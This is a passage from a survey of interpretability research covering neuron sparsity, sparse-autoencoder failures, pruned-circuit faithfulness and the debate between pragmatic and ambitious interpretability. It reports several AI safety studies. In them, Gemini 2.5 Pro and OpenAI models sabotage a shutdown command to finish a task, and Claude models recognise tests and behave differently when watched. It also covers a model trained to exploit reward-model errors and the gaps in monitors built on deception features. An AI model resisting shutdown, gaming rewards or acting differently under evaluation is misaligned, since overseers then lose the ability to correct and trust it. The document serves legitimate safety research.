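Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the pruning on 23 open models, 17 dense and 6 mixture-of-experts, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss as Goodfire and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Even the lower figure is nearly three times the 7.8% that Goodfire reported for its mixture-of-experts model. The number of neurons needed still rose about twentyfold, because the largest Gemma 3 model has about 35 times as many neurons in total as the smallest.

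The falling share of neurons required supports the idea that neurons become more specialised as models grow. But the number required rises, so larger models are harder for a person who wants to follow the computation by reading those neurons. Neither trend shows whether any particular neuron is readable. The results also depend on the threshold, because a stricter limit on the loss would require more neurons in every model.

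testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern, about the text on which researchers test their explanations. People took up mechanistic interpretability partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had foreseen. A neuron that seems to have one job on ordinary text may have another on text that the researchers didn't include. Shone and Dunlap list this among the known problems too, since earlier researchers had found that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. The Colorado neuron's tornado mode was rare enough to miss in a small sample, and rare modes are where one would expect unusual behaviour to come from.

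### What the sceptics dispute

The best-known objections came in October, before the November studies. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which also summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, includes three. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an alignment theory nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that Nanda thought the claim used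 the word "readable" too loosely.

Potts gave feedback on a draft of the paper by Arora and colleagues, so he presumably doesn't object to studying neurons. The November studies also answer part of his complaint, because they replaced an informal essay with experiments that others could repeat, and inneratom-ai soon repeated one. They do less to answer Hilton, because a model with half a million labelled neurons could still be hard to understand if nobody knew how the neurons worked together. Cammarata concedes something close to this, saying that some people took his claims too far, that the news is not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

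Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks both camps are partly right about superposition. Linsefors expects models that are close to full capacity to compress features in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each all communicate through the same 4,096 numbers. If the neurons were in superposition too, interference would occur everywhere, and the machinery to correct the errors would probably use more capacity than the compression saved. Linsefors also points out that Goodfire's parameter decomposition found fewer working components in the MLP layers than there were neurons, whereas superposition should produce more.

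If this is right, readable neurons don't show that dictionary learning was a mistake. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet decomposed the residual stream, where Linsefors still expects overlapping features. The case for transcoders and other tools that replace MLP layers would be weaker, because the neurons they replace might have been as easy to interpret.

### Five meanings of a percentage

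The headline figures from these studies measure different things, so they shouldn't be combined into a single result. All of them are high except one, for which lower is better.

| What the researchers counted | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer neurons that are easily interpretable | Retrained InceptionV1 | 99–100% |
| Neuron poles with one main job | Qwen3-32B | about 90% |
| Activations in the chosen experts that the model could lose for a 2.9% rise in loss | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.2% |
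| Correct predictions of firing, against random text | Goodfire's neuron descriptions | 95% |
| Cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | Open models | about 1% or fewer |

The 92.2% figure measures how much of the activity matters, and a model could pass that test with neurons that nobody understood. The 90% figure is consistent with each pole having other, smaller roles. The 95% figure would be lower if the test required using the descriptions to distinguish texts that activate a neuron from similar texts. The 1% figure measures what a neuron contributes in a single case, not the variety of inputs that activate it.

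A single neuron can therefore pass one test and fail another. The "John" neuron does well when judged by what it adds, but its automatic description would be a poor guide to its role. The Colorado neuron has one main role, but someone who knew only that role would not expect the tornadoes. Results also depend on the cut-off. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), which studies small networks trained on mathematical tasks, finds that many neurons specialise in one cluster of inputs without any special training. It reports how many score above one half on its measure of monosemanticity, and a stricter cut-off would give a smaller number.

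In 2020 Olah and colleagues required much more evidence before calling a curve detector understood. They checked the images that activated it most and those that activated it moderately, rotated the images to see where it stopped firing, and traced its connections to earlier and later layers. Finally, they set all the weights of a replacement by hand, using only their explanation, and it behaved much like the original. None of the percentages in the table is based on such thorough tests, and repeating them for the 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would take a very long time.

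## Whether the readable parts show what the model computes

Olah and colleagues tested their account of a curve detector by building a working replacement from it. Few later explanations have passed such a demanding test, and a description can be easy to follow without matching what the model does. Dictionary learning clearly carries this risk, because its features belong to a second network. The risk seems smaller with interpretable training, because the parts are the model's own. But even OpenAI's weight-sparse models are too large to read whole, so researchers read pruned circuits instead. These are smaller networks that may do the task differently from the full model.

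### Putting a dictionary back into the model

One check is to run the model on a dictionary's reconstruction instead of the real activations and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Researchers usually compare the rise in loss with the rise from setting all the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues objected that this makes poor dictionaries look good, because a model predicts terribly when its residual stream is set to zero. They preferred to work out how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss.

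Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, and versions trained with a tenth and a hundredth of the compute have losses of 2.3 and 2.7. Zeroing the residual stream gives a loss of 12. If the loss with the dictionary in place is 2.3, the usual measure is (12 − 2.3)/(12 − 2.0), or 97%. The compute-equivalent measure is only 10%, because the model trained with a tenth of the compute has the same loss. A dictionary that raised the loss to 2.7 would score 93% on the usual measure but 1% on the compute-equivalent measure.

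OpenAI's 16-million-feature GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2% on the usual measure and 10% on the compute-equivalent one. Researchers have rarely reported the compute-equivalent figure for later SAEs, so it is hard to say how much SAEs have improved. The closest later results are the 12% and 27% for Goodfire's parameter decomposition of a small model.

Most of the compute used to train a large model goes toward small improvements in loss, so losing a little information can raise the loss as much as a large cut in training compute would. A figure of 10% therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the features are missing. Nor would a high figure prove that the dictionary had revealed any structure, because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly just by giving each one its own feature.

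### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well using features that don't match the model's own. One way this happens is feature splitting. Anthropic's largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had already split San Francisco into 11 features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate features for tokens beginning with a capital L and a lower-case l in one of the Gemma Scope SAEs. This split is fairly harmless, because a researcher can easily find both features. Splitting is worse if it replaces a general feature that the model uses, such as one for punctuation, with separate features for commas, full stops and question marks.

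*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that when researchers doubled the size of a dictionary, only a third of the features in the larger one represented new concepts. The rest represented much the same concepts as before, but more sparsely. What counts as one feature therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

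Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" as two directions at right angles, each of length one. The second feature never appears without the first, so an accurate dictionary needs both, at strength 1 each, whenever the word is "short". The sparsity penalty is proportional to the sum of these strengths, which is 2. The dictionary could instead leave "starts with S" off and use a single feature pointing halfway between the two directions, with a strength of √2. The reconstruction is still exact, but the sum falls to about 1.41. Training therefore favours a "starts with S" feature that stays off when the word is "short".

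Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", where a feature for that specific word fired instead. The "short" feature pointed only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of information about the first letter. Switching it off badly damaged the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, switching it off made no significant difference.

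They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly activates in its place. Someone tracing a circuit could wrongly conclude that the model ignores the first letter of "short", when the gap is in the dictionary. A monitor built on a "deception" feature could have similar gaps, and its owner would have no easy way to predict where they are.

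### Training the dictionary again

If a dictionary finds the model's own features, a second one trained from different random starting weights should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if its two encoder directions and its two decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

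For SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between training runs. Smaller SAEs trained on a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, shared 42%. When nine of these smaller SAEs were compared, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others. Some of the unshared features were readable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest match in the other SAE was unrelated. So each run misses readable features that another run would find.

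Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because the unstable ones fire less often. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

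Different runs found different unstable features, but the directions lay in much the same region of activation space, which suggests that the features were not just noise. For example, a model might use a flat plane to represent a group of related properties. One run might find features that point north and east in that plane, and another might find features that point north-east and north-west. The two runs would share no features, even though both had found the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 20 features in such a plane and 80 elsewhere. The 80 reappeared almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. They don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause. Where it does apply, the individual labels describe only the axes found in one run, and researchers would do better to study the plane.

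### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Readable features could also come from the text rather than from anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models with randomized weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in new passages activated the feature.

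In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. When the researchers replaced each token's usual vector with fresh random noise in the trained model, the descriptions did hardly better than chance, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure. The gap between trained and random models was wider for small models. This fits an earlier Anthropic result, in which a trained one-layer transformer scored clearly higher than a random one.

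A random network still gives the word "dog" a fairly consistent pattern of activations wherever it appears. An SAE can learn a feature for that pattern, and the description "the word *dog*" will then predict it very well. A good average score is therefore not evidence of learned computation. The control doesn't rule out other kinds of features in dictionaries for trained models, however. Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained models fired on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those of random models fired on only one or a few. A random network also couldn't produce Anthropic's steering results, because it has no coherent behaviour to steer.

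The seed test does separate the two cases. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, most stable features vanished, though some automatic descriptions still scored highly.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the dictionary random instead of the model. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or allowed the decoder's directions to move only while their cosine similarity with the starting directions stayed at 0.8 or more. On four standard tests, these constrained SAEs came close to fully trained ones:

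| Test | Constrained SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts in the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The loosest constraint is a weaker control than it sounds because it still allows a good deal of learning. A direction that keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to that starting point. Still, the near-tie means that these tests can't establish that training has found the right directions. A second experiment supports this, using artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. Each SAE was given the correct size and sparsity. Four designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK design recovered 43% of the true features,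 while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all common ones.

### Repairs to the dictionary

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, address splitting and absorption. Bussmann and colleagues train several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors from using only the first m features, for several values of m:

Loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

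Suppose the dictionary sizes are 100, 1,000 and 10,000 features. The first 100 features have to reconstruct the activations as well as they can by themselves. If the "starts with S" feature is among them and the "short" feature comes later, the smallest dictionary's error rises when "starts with S" fails to fire on "short", because that dictionary doesn't include the later feature to compensate.

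In an artificial test with a known hierarchy of features, the Matryoshka SAE recovered the features, while an ordinary SAE absorbed the general ones into the specific ones. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues report that the Matryoshka SAE had significantly less absorption and less overlap between features, and did better at probing and at removing chosen concepts, though its reconstruction was slightly worse. They also found that many of these results held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other designs got worse.

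*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested design doesn't guarantee the same features from one training run to the next. The Matryoshka SAE was also among the three designs that recovered less than a tenth of the features in the artificial data. In the GPT-2 experiments, a related design that nests different levels of sparsity reduced the share of unstable features from 9.8% to 2.8%, while the variance explained fell from 89.2% to 87.6%. The older L1 design had almost no unstable features at similar sparsity, but explained only 83.3% of the variance.

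Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by pooling features from several runs and building a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as a standard dictionary. The method requires training several dictionaries to produce one.

Another repair is to train the dictionary for its effect on the model's output. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains SAEs this way so that they use their capacity on features that affect predictions. It reports that results were consistent across seeds at a range of layers and sparsity levels, but it compared only two seeds. As with transcoders, such a dictionary might produce the right output through features that the model doesn't use. Because the dictionary is trained on the output loss, that loss is no longer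 an independent check, and researchers need other evidence that the intermediate steps match the model's.

### Pruned circuits under test

OpenAI's weight-sparse circuits have a similar problem, because the pruning method searches for the smallest set of nodes that can do a task. In February 2026 jacob_drori, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and tried the method on three language tasks. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked readable. But on a task about question marks, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks.

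The first test of faithfulness used a nonsensical task. After a sentence opening such as "when Leo", followed by an action, the model normally predicts "he" or "she". The altered task required "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability of over 95%. The original task needed only about 10 nodes, so the altered task was harder, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit for something the full model has no reason to compute.

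Pruning can create the behaviour that a circuit is meant to explain, because it can delete the nodes that work against that behaviour. If one node happens to push weakly towards "is" after male names and a dozen others push against it, deleting the dozen produces a circuit that predicts "is" even if the full model does not.

Circuits for the genuine tasks also differed from the full model. In one circuit, an attention head that normally attends back to the name spread its attention evenly over all the words. The head still worked because the circuit had kept only the value channels that respond to names. In another, a node distinguished questions from statements, which it did not do in the full model. In both cases, reading the circuit would have given a clear but wrong account of what the part does in the full model.

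In the most worrying test, many pruned circuits failed on new kinds of sentences. In sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. The full model got 81% of sentences with two people of the same gender right, so it can't mainly have been using that shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability in these same-gender sentences.

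This is strong evidence against the pruning method as jacob_drori used it, but weaker evidence about OpenAI's published circuits, because OpenAI replaced the deleted activations with their averages, while the replication set them to zero. Zeroing gave smaller circuits and, as jacob_drori acknowledges, possibly less faithful ones. OpenAI checked its circuits by removing them from the full model, which shows that the nodes matter but not that they play the same role there as in the pruned model. The bracket-counting circuit has better support, because its predictions about the unpruned model were correct.

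The results do not count against training models with sparse weights either, as jacob_drori says. They leave open whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits if researchers required the circuits to be faithful.

A pruned model has smaller activations, so the final normalisation step scales them up more than usual, which can exaggerate the effect of a few nodes. Holding the scaling at its original values to correct this made the circuits much larger. It improved their answers on same-gender sentences in the larger model but worsened them in the smaller one.

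In the comments, a researcher who helped develop parameter decomposition reported seeing the same problem in that method and suspected, but had not checked, that it also affected recent work on neurons. The researcher suggested testing circuits with the random or deliberately damaging deletions that parameter decomposition already uses, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient set of deletions. A search for damaging deletions could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in particular inputs, so the researcher's team uses the same set of deletions for a whole batch of inputs.

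### A common set of tests

Researchers could run the same tests, with some adjustments, on SAE features, sparse models, parameter components and neurons. So far they have mostly run each test on only some of these.

| Test | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|
| Convert the rise in loss into lost training compute | GPT-4 autoencoder, parameter components |
| Remove random or deliberately damaging sets of other parts | Parameter components |
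| Repeat the method from another random start | SAEs, transcoders, pruned circuits |
| Apply the method where there is nothing to find | SAEs on random networks, pruning on a nonsense task |
| Predict the full model's mistakes on new inputs | OpenAI's bracket-counting circuit |
| Compare the result with known parts | SAEs, transcoders, parameter components in toy networks |

The compute test needs the most care because a model's own neurons reproduce its computation exactly, as do all the weights of a sparse model. A fair comparison would have to allow each method the same number of active parts per token. The seed test means little for the neurons of a finished model, which don't change unless someone retrains it.

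No published study appears to have compared all four on one model. The closest is *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), which compares neurons with transcoders. At each token, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most strongly activated neurons, counting each neuron's two poles separately, as Cammarata does. With a small trained correction to the layer's output, these neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although they reconstructed the layer's output worse. Some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct therefore evidently matters little for the predictions.

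Many transcoder features were near copies of single neurons. Across 13 published transcoders, these copies typically made up about half of all feature activations in the later layers. To see whether the other features matched the model's computation, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the layer and the transcoder respond to tiny changes in their input. A transcoder for Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron copies alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05.

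The seed test gave a similar result. When the researchers twice trained transcoders with about a million features, only about 22,000 features appeared both times. The layer has 20,480 neuron features, counting both poles. About half of the recurring features were copies of neurons.

These results favour neurons in the later layers, but transcoders did better in some comparisons. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Neurons were also harder to interpret when the test included their weaker activations. Some of the transcoders may have needed better training, since in one set-up many features that were not neuron copies had barely moved from their random starting directions. And a test of tiny changes can miss how a layer responds to large ones, such as switching a feature off.

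The sparse model that Korznikov and colleagues trained on children's stories would allow a more decisive comparison because its parts are known. In every configuration the team tried, including Matryoshka designs, transcoders matched the output directions of the model's neurons at least one and a half times as well as SAEs did. The team also trained an ordinary layer, with an eighth as many neurons, to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the ordinary layer mixed roughly 150 of the original ones, and one combined body parts with expressions of time. Researchers could use that layer to test whether dictionaries, parameter components or the neurons themselves recover the known parts. However, the layer is small and comes from a small model, and the experiment forced its neurons to mix this thoroughly. Neurons in a large model may be less mixed.

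## Full understanding or immediate use

How closely an explanation has to match a model's computation depends on what the explanation is for. Understanding a whole network requires a close match, but researchers who only want to stop a model from behaving differently during safety tests can use any method that works, even one that explains very little. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team and Leo Gao of OpenAI published opposing views on which aim should come first. A year later, Anthropic's team, which had done more than any other to promote decomposing models after training, moved closer to DeepMind's view.

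### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

Google DeepMind's team announced that over the past year it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering, which tries to explain a network more or less completely, to what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team was disappointed with the progress that it and others had made towards full understanding. Most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, such as large models acting in complex environments and reasoning at length. Models had also become capable enough for researchers to study some safety problems directly.

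The team recommends starting from a "North Star", a goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. The systems it worries about don't exist yet, so researchers then choose a proxy task, a test on today's models that measures progress towards the goal. Examples include finding the hidden goal of a specially trained model and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The team advises trying simple methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only if those fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, but should then look for a task that confirms they have found something.

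In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew part of this lesson from his team's work on sparse autoencoders. In the first half of 2024 the team mostly tried to improve reconstruction, and Nanda did not think this had taught them much. Nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. The team learned more once it asked what autoencoders could do, which led to the probing results of March 2025.

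Nanda's main example of useful work came from Anthropic. In pre-release tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared the model's activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user. They subtracted the difference while the model ran, and misaligned behaviour reappeared in about 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The subtracted vector could also have contained something that caused the bad behaviour directly, although the DeepMind team doubted it.

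### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

One of the team's own examples did not use activations. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model worked through maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. The third time it ran the command, it also received a warning that running it again would shut the model down. If it complied, it could not submit its answers.

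The researchers began by reading Gemini's written reasoning. In every run where Gemini was warned in advance about shutdown and didn't comply, its reasoning discussed finishing the task or saving its progress. The researchers suspected that Gemini couldn't tell which instruction took priority, so they changed the instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if Gemini ran the command immediately.

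| Version of the experiment | Compliance over 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

The clearer instructions also removed the resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, so its true failure rate in this setting is probably below 0.3%. The team did not expect the same wording to work everywhere, and Palisade's own clarified prompts had reduced resistance but not eliminated it.

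The experiment convincingly shows what triggered the behaviour, but the reasoning behind it is still open to dispute. One reader argued that a model might recognise that staying on is useful for almost any goal and still give more weight to an explicit instruction. Such a model would produce the same results. One of the researchers replied that the wish to finish this particular task was enough to explain the results. The researcher claimed only that the experiment no longer counted as evidence for a more general drive, not that it ruled one out.

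### The case for full understanding

Gao's first argument in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) concerns cases like this, where different explanations predict the same behaviour. Gao's example is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. A model that behaves well because it shares its developers' aims might pass the same tests as one that does so to avoid detection. Gao compares testing from outside to finding a software fault by printing a few values at a time. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state, can reveal several wrong assumptions at once, including some the programmer did not know they had made.

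Gao's second argument is about future systems, which will probably differ greatly from current ones. Researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. He thinks that many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point, and that the people using them are hoping they last long enough.

Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious research lacks feedback. He can't define full understanding exactly, but he proposes tests that come progressively closer to it. In one, researchers replace a feature's real activations with those predicted from its written explanation, and check whether the model still performs well. In another, they test whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions, so researchers use weaker ones and try to pass stricter ones over time. Researchers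 may have little incentive to do this, because a more rigorous result may look no more impressive than an earlier, looser one. Gao argues that the field should therefore value rigour more.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares OpenAI's weight-sparse circuits with a well-known circuit from 2022. The older circuit explains how a language model works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. It contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and leaves out the MLP layers. Gao says the sparse models handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. OpenAI also used a slightly stricter test. It replaced the parts outside the circuit with their averages over all the training text, whereas the older study averaged over examples of the task.

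The reduction is large, but it comes from comparing a model trained to have simple circuits with an ordinary one. Gao acknowledges this, and guesses that researchers could extend the method to existing models. Two months later, jacob_drori's replication showed that circuits pruned in a similar way can misrepresent how the full model works, so smaller circuits alone are not enough to show the kind of progress Gao wants. Gao's next goal is an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. He expects that building it would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the possible benefit justifies a large bet. These are his own views, not those of OpenAI's whole interpretability team.

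### What each side answers

A reader who favoured the pragmatic approach replied that full understanding was unattainable, because models learn more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Answering one question at a time would not help much, since guaranteeing an answer requires ruling out any hidden structure elsewhere in the network that could change it. A strong but uncertain argument might be possible, but even this is difficult, partly because other parts of a network sometimes compensate when researchers remove one. The reader also asked why work that aims for an uncertain argument should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic.

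A reader on Gao's side pointed out that many pragmatic methods select or train models against a warning sign. This risks producing models that hide the bad behaviour, as does Goodfire's use of probes as rewards. With a fuller understanding, developers might correct the cause of the behaviour instead. This is a good reason to want that understanding, but it doesn't show how soon anyone could have it.

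The DeepMind team anticipated the objection that great discoveries come from curiosity rather than planning. It conceded that this might be true and wanted part of the field to keep working that way. But it thought too many researchers already preferred curiosity-driven projects, so its argument was about what the next researcher should work on. It also said it would welcome a complex method that proved useful on an important task.

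The two positions overlap in practice, because a proxy task can be a test of understanding. The DeepMind team's simplest example is to predict the effect of an intervention and then check the prediction. OpenAI's researchers did something similar when they used their bracket-counting circuit to predict the full model's mistakes. The two sides disagree mainly about methods that explain a little more each year but have no practical use yet. Gao would keep working on them, whereas the DeepMind team would set a deadline. Who is right depends largely on how soon dangerous systems arrive and how much they resemble today's.

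*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the two approaches among six orientations in the field, alongside automated interpretability and models that interpret themselves. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a reply to Nanda and Gao, favours training AI assistants to interpret models. An assistant could learn to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, using far more data than a person could study, and then answer people's questions. In the paper's main example, an encoder reduces the activations to a few concepts, and a separate decoder has to answer from those concepts alone. People can inspect this bottleneck to see what the answer was based on. Less than five months later, Anthropic published a tool with a similar bottleneck made of ordinary text.

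### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved substantially away from its long-term aim of decomposing models into components. The team now gave more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey had taken decomposition about as far as anyone, having led the crosscoder work and the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gao's plan to understand a series of small models completely would be hard to fit into 18 months.

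Anthropic had been doing work of this kind for at least a year. Lindsey's team had made Claude Sonnet 4.5 easier to test by subtracting a vector. But in late 2025, Lindsey still disagreed with DeepMind about how to do such research. He preferred to explore a striking behaviour with whatever tools were available, and found objective tasks useful for checking the result but not particularly helpful during the exploration.

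Two of Anthropic's tools from 2026, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, are examples of this change. Like the Fellows' studies of ordinary neurons, they don't use a learned sparse dictionary. Both turn activations into words that a researcher can read immediately, but neither shows the steps of the computation, which attribution graphs try to show.

### Translating activations into text

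Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool with two modules, which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbaliser, receives an activation vector h and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the activation reconstructor, reads only the explanation and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the squared difference between the two:

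Loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where the verbaliser writes z from h

The researchers give the verbaliser the vector by putting it into the prompt in place of one token's vector. The verbaliser then writes text as usual. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one h came from, followed by a learned linear step that produces its estimate, AR(z).

The reconstructor can learn directly from its errors, but the verbaliser can't because choosing words is a discrete step that blocks the gradient. Anthropic therefore trained the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. If the verbaliser writes three explanations of one vector and the reconstructor's errors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the second explanation more likely and the first less likely.

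This loss doesn't require the text to make sense, so the two modules could develop a code that people can't read. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both modules on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalising the verbaliser for changing too much. The reconstructions explained about 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations after the first stage, and 60 to 80% in the finished versions. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the meaning of the text.

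The tool is still an autoencoder in the sense that it compresses a vector, rebuilds it and learns from the error. But its bottleneck is a passage of text instead of a sparse dictionary, so it doesn't assume that each activation is a sum of a few fixed directions. Text can also express combinations of ideas that no dictionary has an entry for. The disadvantage is that the encoder and decoder are themselves large language models, so a researcher can't tell which part of an activation led the verbaliser to write a particular sentence, whereas they can calculate how an activation switched on an SAE feature.

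An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations repeatedly described the user as a native speaker of that language, often well before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response, and found some in the data. In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492, but Opus ignored it and reported the correct answer, 491. The explanations suggested that Opus had already worked out the answer. Attribution graphs supported this, so Anthropic's older tools were still useful for checking the new one.

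The team also looked for signs that Opus had recognised a test without saying so. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), these signs appeared in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although Opus never mentioned any suspicion in that test. They also appeared on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can directly observe whether the model recognised a test, so the researchers checked whether the rate of these signs changed as expected. It generally fell when they made prompts more realistic, and rose or fell when they steered the model towards or away from representing a test. This supports using the rate for comparisons, but the exact percentages depend on arbitrary choices, such as counting a transcript if any of 50 sampled tokens shows a sign.

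### The auditing game without training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit reward models. This time an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the model's underlying motive. In some runs, the agent did not have the training data that the successful human teams had. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew its odd habits, such as recommending chocolate, exploited errors in reward models, and not just list the habits.

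Anthropic reports that, without the training data, agents succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent prompted the model for a recipe, saw it add chocolate, and found explanations that linked this to known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for individual biases but not the concept that connected them.

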